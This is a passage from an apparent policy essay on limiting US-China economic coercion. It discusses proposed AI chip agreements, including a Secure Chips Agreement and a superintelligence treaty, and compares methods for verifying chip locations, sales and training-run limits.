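These principles are weaker than a mutual limit because a government can drop a rule it made for itself without losing anything from its rival. They could still support one. If a government publishes its exit condition, the target knows what it would gain by complying. Blanchard's warning about empty threats also applies. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States authorised broad sanctions but used them cautiously, and some people think this encouraged Putin to invade Ukraine in 2022. Similarly, if a government promises to answer every breach of a limit and then overlooks one, its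 rival will expect it to overlook the next.

### Chip agreements on the nuclear model

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a different way to make limits last, by tying them to access. Countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Suppliers may not export nuclear material to countries that refuse the inspections.

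In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international AI agency would set safety and security standards for training the most powerful AI models and check whether each country enforced them. Members would stop selling large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by meeting the standards.

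The agreement would need active support from only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield estimates that it would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. Buyers could not evade it for long by stockpiling, because AI developers need each new generation of chips to remain competitive. This need also makes future access valuable, as the repeated game requires.

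Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. Suppliers would first give every top AI chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies. They would then assign responsibility for each chip to its latest holder and audit a random sample. Next they would require security features in the chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the regime only in the last phase.

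Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and create an unequal divide between states, as critics say the nuclear treaty does. Belfield replied in 2024 to the charge that it would antagonise China, arguing that the existing controls cut off all access, while the agreement offered a way to regain it. That argument is weaker now because China has been able to seek licences for the H200 since January 2026 without opening its AI projects to foreign inspectors. China would therefore probably join only for access to much better chips.

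Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that such AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods.

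The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a little below the level of DeepSeek's V3. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third of its previous level each year.

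| | Secure Chips Agreement | Superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What suppliers give up | Large chip sales to countries without approved safeguards | All untracked chip production, and most sales to non-members |
| What the United States gives up | Some control over its own AI rules | Its lead in AI, and all training above the upper threshold |
| What China gives up | Secrecy about its largest AI projects, if it joins | The chance to overtake the United States, and the same training |
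| Who inspects | An international AI agency | American and Chinese inspectors, and a shared technical body |
| What non-members are offered | Access to top chips once they comply | Access to chips if they join; otherwise a presumption of refusal, and possible sanctions |

The treaty is the more equal of the two. The United States and China would each have a veto over its main decisions, and both would face the same thresholds. But transfers of chipmaking equipment between members would need the consent of both governments, so the United States could keep blocking lithography machines for China. Scher and colleagues want stricter rules for this equipment because a country could join, build chip factories and then withdraw.

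The repeated game is a poor model of this treaty. If a government believes that superintelligence would give it permanent dominance, the reward for cheating is far more than 5 and it need not fear punishment afterwards, so inspectors would have to catch a violation before it succeeded. If both governments believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, cheating has no reward, and each mainly needs assurance that the other believes it too. The treaty therefore depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on how its penalties are designed. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet, and propose starting with transparency measures.

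### What each side could check

Less ambitious limits need much less verification. The table sets out what the other side could use to check five kinds of promise.

| Limit | How to check it | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new listings or ownership rules | Published rules | Now | Misses private letters and slower licensing |
| A minimum flow of rare earths | Customs data | Now | Arrives late, and cannot separate weak demand from refused licences |
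| A cap on AI chip sales | A chip registry, compared with customs data | Near-term | Misses sales that nobody reports |
| Chips stay in an agreed country | Location checks and random returns | Within about a year | Chips in storage do not answer |
| No training run above a set size | Inspectors; later, meters on chips | Inspectors now; meters after years of research | Exposes commercial and military secrets |

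The readiness estimates draw on two sources. Ansari rated 20 methods, and in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for methods the United States could introduce in about a year.

Customs data work best when both countries publish them, because each can compare its own records with the other's. CSIS used only public figures to show the fall in Chinese shipments to Japan. Chips are harder to follow because they pass through several countries. The gap between Chinese and Taiwanese figures for their server trade shows that records can differ widely even when both sides report honestly.

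A registry would help by recording each chip's serial number and owner. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could then pick numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sold them to a smuggler would have trouble getting them back in time. If 10 per cent of a large stock of chips had gone missing, a random request for 30 chips from that stock would include none of the missing ones only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the requests would add little work.

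Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a coded question to a chip, which signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. If a server in Singapore gets the answer 10 milliseconds after sending the question, the signal cannot have travelled more than 1,500 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

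The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it elsewhere, or takes control of one of the servers. It also doesn't work on a chip that is still in a crate. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

On-site inspections are the most mature method, but a determined smuggler can still deceive an inspector. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of a scheme to replace machines already sent to China with dummy servers bearing copied serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the inspected company submit its representatives' credentials in advance, and that inspectors check them on arrival and test whether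 the machines run.

Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. The IAEA's visits to declared sites in Iraq did not uncover its secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency later began to use a wider range of information about each country. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that verification of an AI agreement would fail first at detecting hidden computing capacity. Following new chips is feasible because so few companies make them, but finding old ones gets harder as the permitted amount shrinks. Satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, while the superintelligence treaty would require governments to find groups as small as 17.

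Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, that linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The researchers located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. They used public sources and looked for large sites, so intelligence agencies could find more, but a rival would still have to accept considerable uncertainty about the rest.

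Checking how someone uses a chip is harder still. An inspector can watch a data centre's power use and network traffic, but a meter that counts operations on the chip would be less intrusive. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise found that physical inspections could start immediately, while most other methods needed years of research. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more inspectors.

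Most of these methods would let the United States check foreign buyers without giving China equal means to check the United States. Chinese officials already worry about whether American chips are safe to use, and would be especially suspicious of a chip that reports its location to a server run by Nvidia. A mutual system would need servers that both sides trust and equal inspection rights. Ansari expects more resistance to devices that can switch chips off remotely, since they would give the countries that make the chips a power over everyone else's computing that the IAEA does not have over nuclear plants.

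### Three objections

Supporters of strict chip controls would object that the controls are meant to deny China chips. Kilcrease's definition of economic pressure includes measures meant to limit another country's capabilities without changing its behaviour. If Washington thinks that slowing Chinese AI is worth any likely retaliation, it may score mutual controls at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. The threat of future retaliation would then not persuade it to hold back, however much it valued the future, because it would prefer mutual controls to mutual restraint.

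This is a good reason to leave the most advanced chips out of a first agreement, but a weak justification for the ethane controls or for rules that surprise a carmaker in a third country. CSIS argues that giving up such measures would help preserve the controls that protect military advantages. But China cares most about chips, so a deal without them has to offer it something else. Limits on ownership rules and a fair process for getting off the Entity List would be valuable to the thousands of Chinese companies that the Affiliates Rule would cover.

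A second objection follows from Camba's argument: if American leverage lasts and Chinese leverage fades, the United States could wait for a better bargain. But new refineries will take years to open, and American factories need magnets in the meantime. Camba acknowledges that rare-earth pressure made Washington suspend the Affiliates Rule. Waiting also assumes that China will not find another chokepoint, but CSIS thinks it will. Negotiations are most likely to fail if both governments believe that waiting will strengthen their position.

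The third objection is that limits would legitimise coercion. If a convention protected medicine but did not cover magnets, a government could claim it was allowed to withhold magnets. Two great powers might also agree to spare each other and put more pressure on smaller countries, as when China put more pressure on Japan during the US-China truce. The nuclear model has a similar problem, because it uses an embargo to make outsiders join.

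The laws of war offer a partial answer. The Geneva Conventions restrict how armies fight without making it lawful to start a war. An economic agreement could likewise state that it permits nothing trade law forbids, and could extend its limits to controls on third countries. Japan would need a say in drafting that clause and a right to invoke it, since neither the United States nor China has much reason to enforce it on Japan's behalf.
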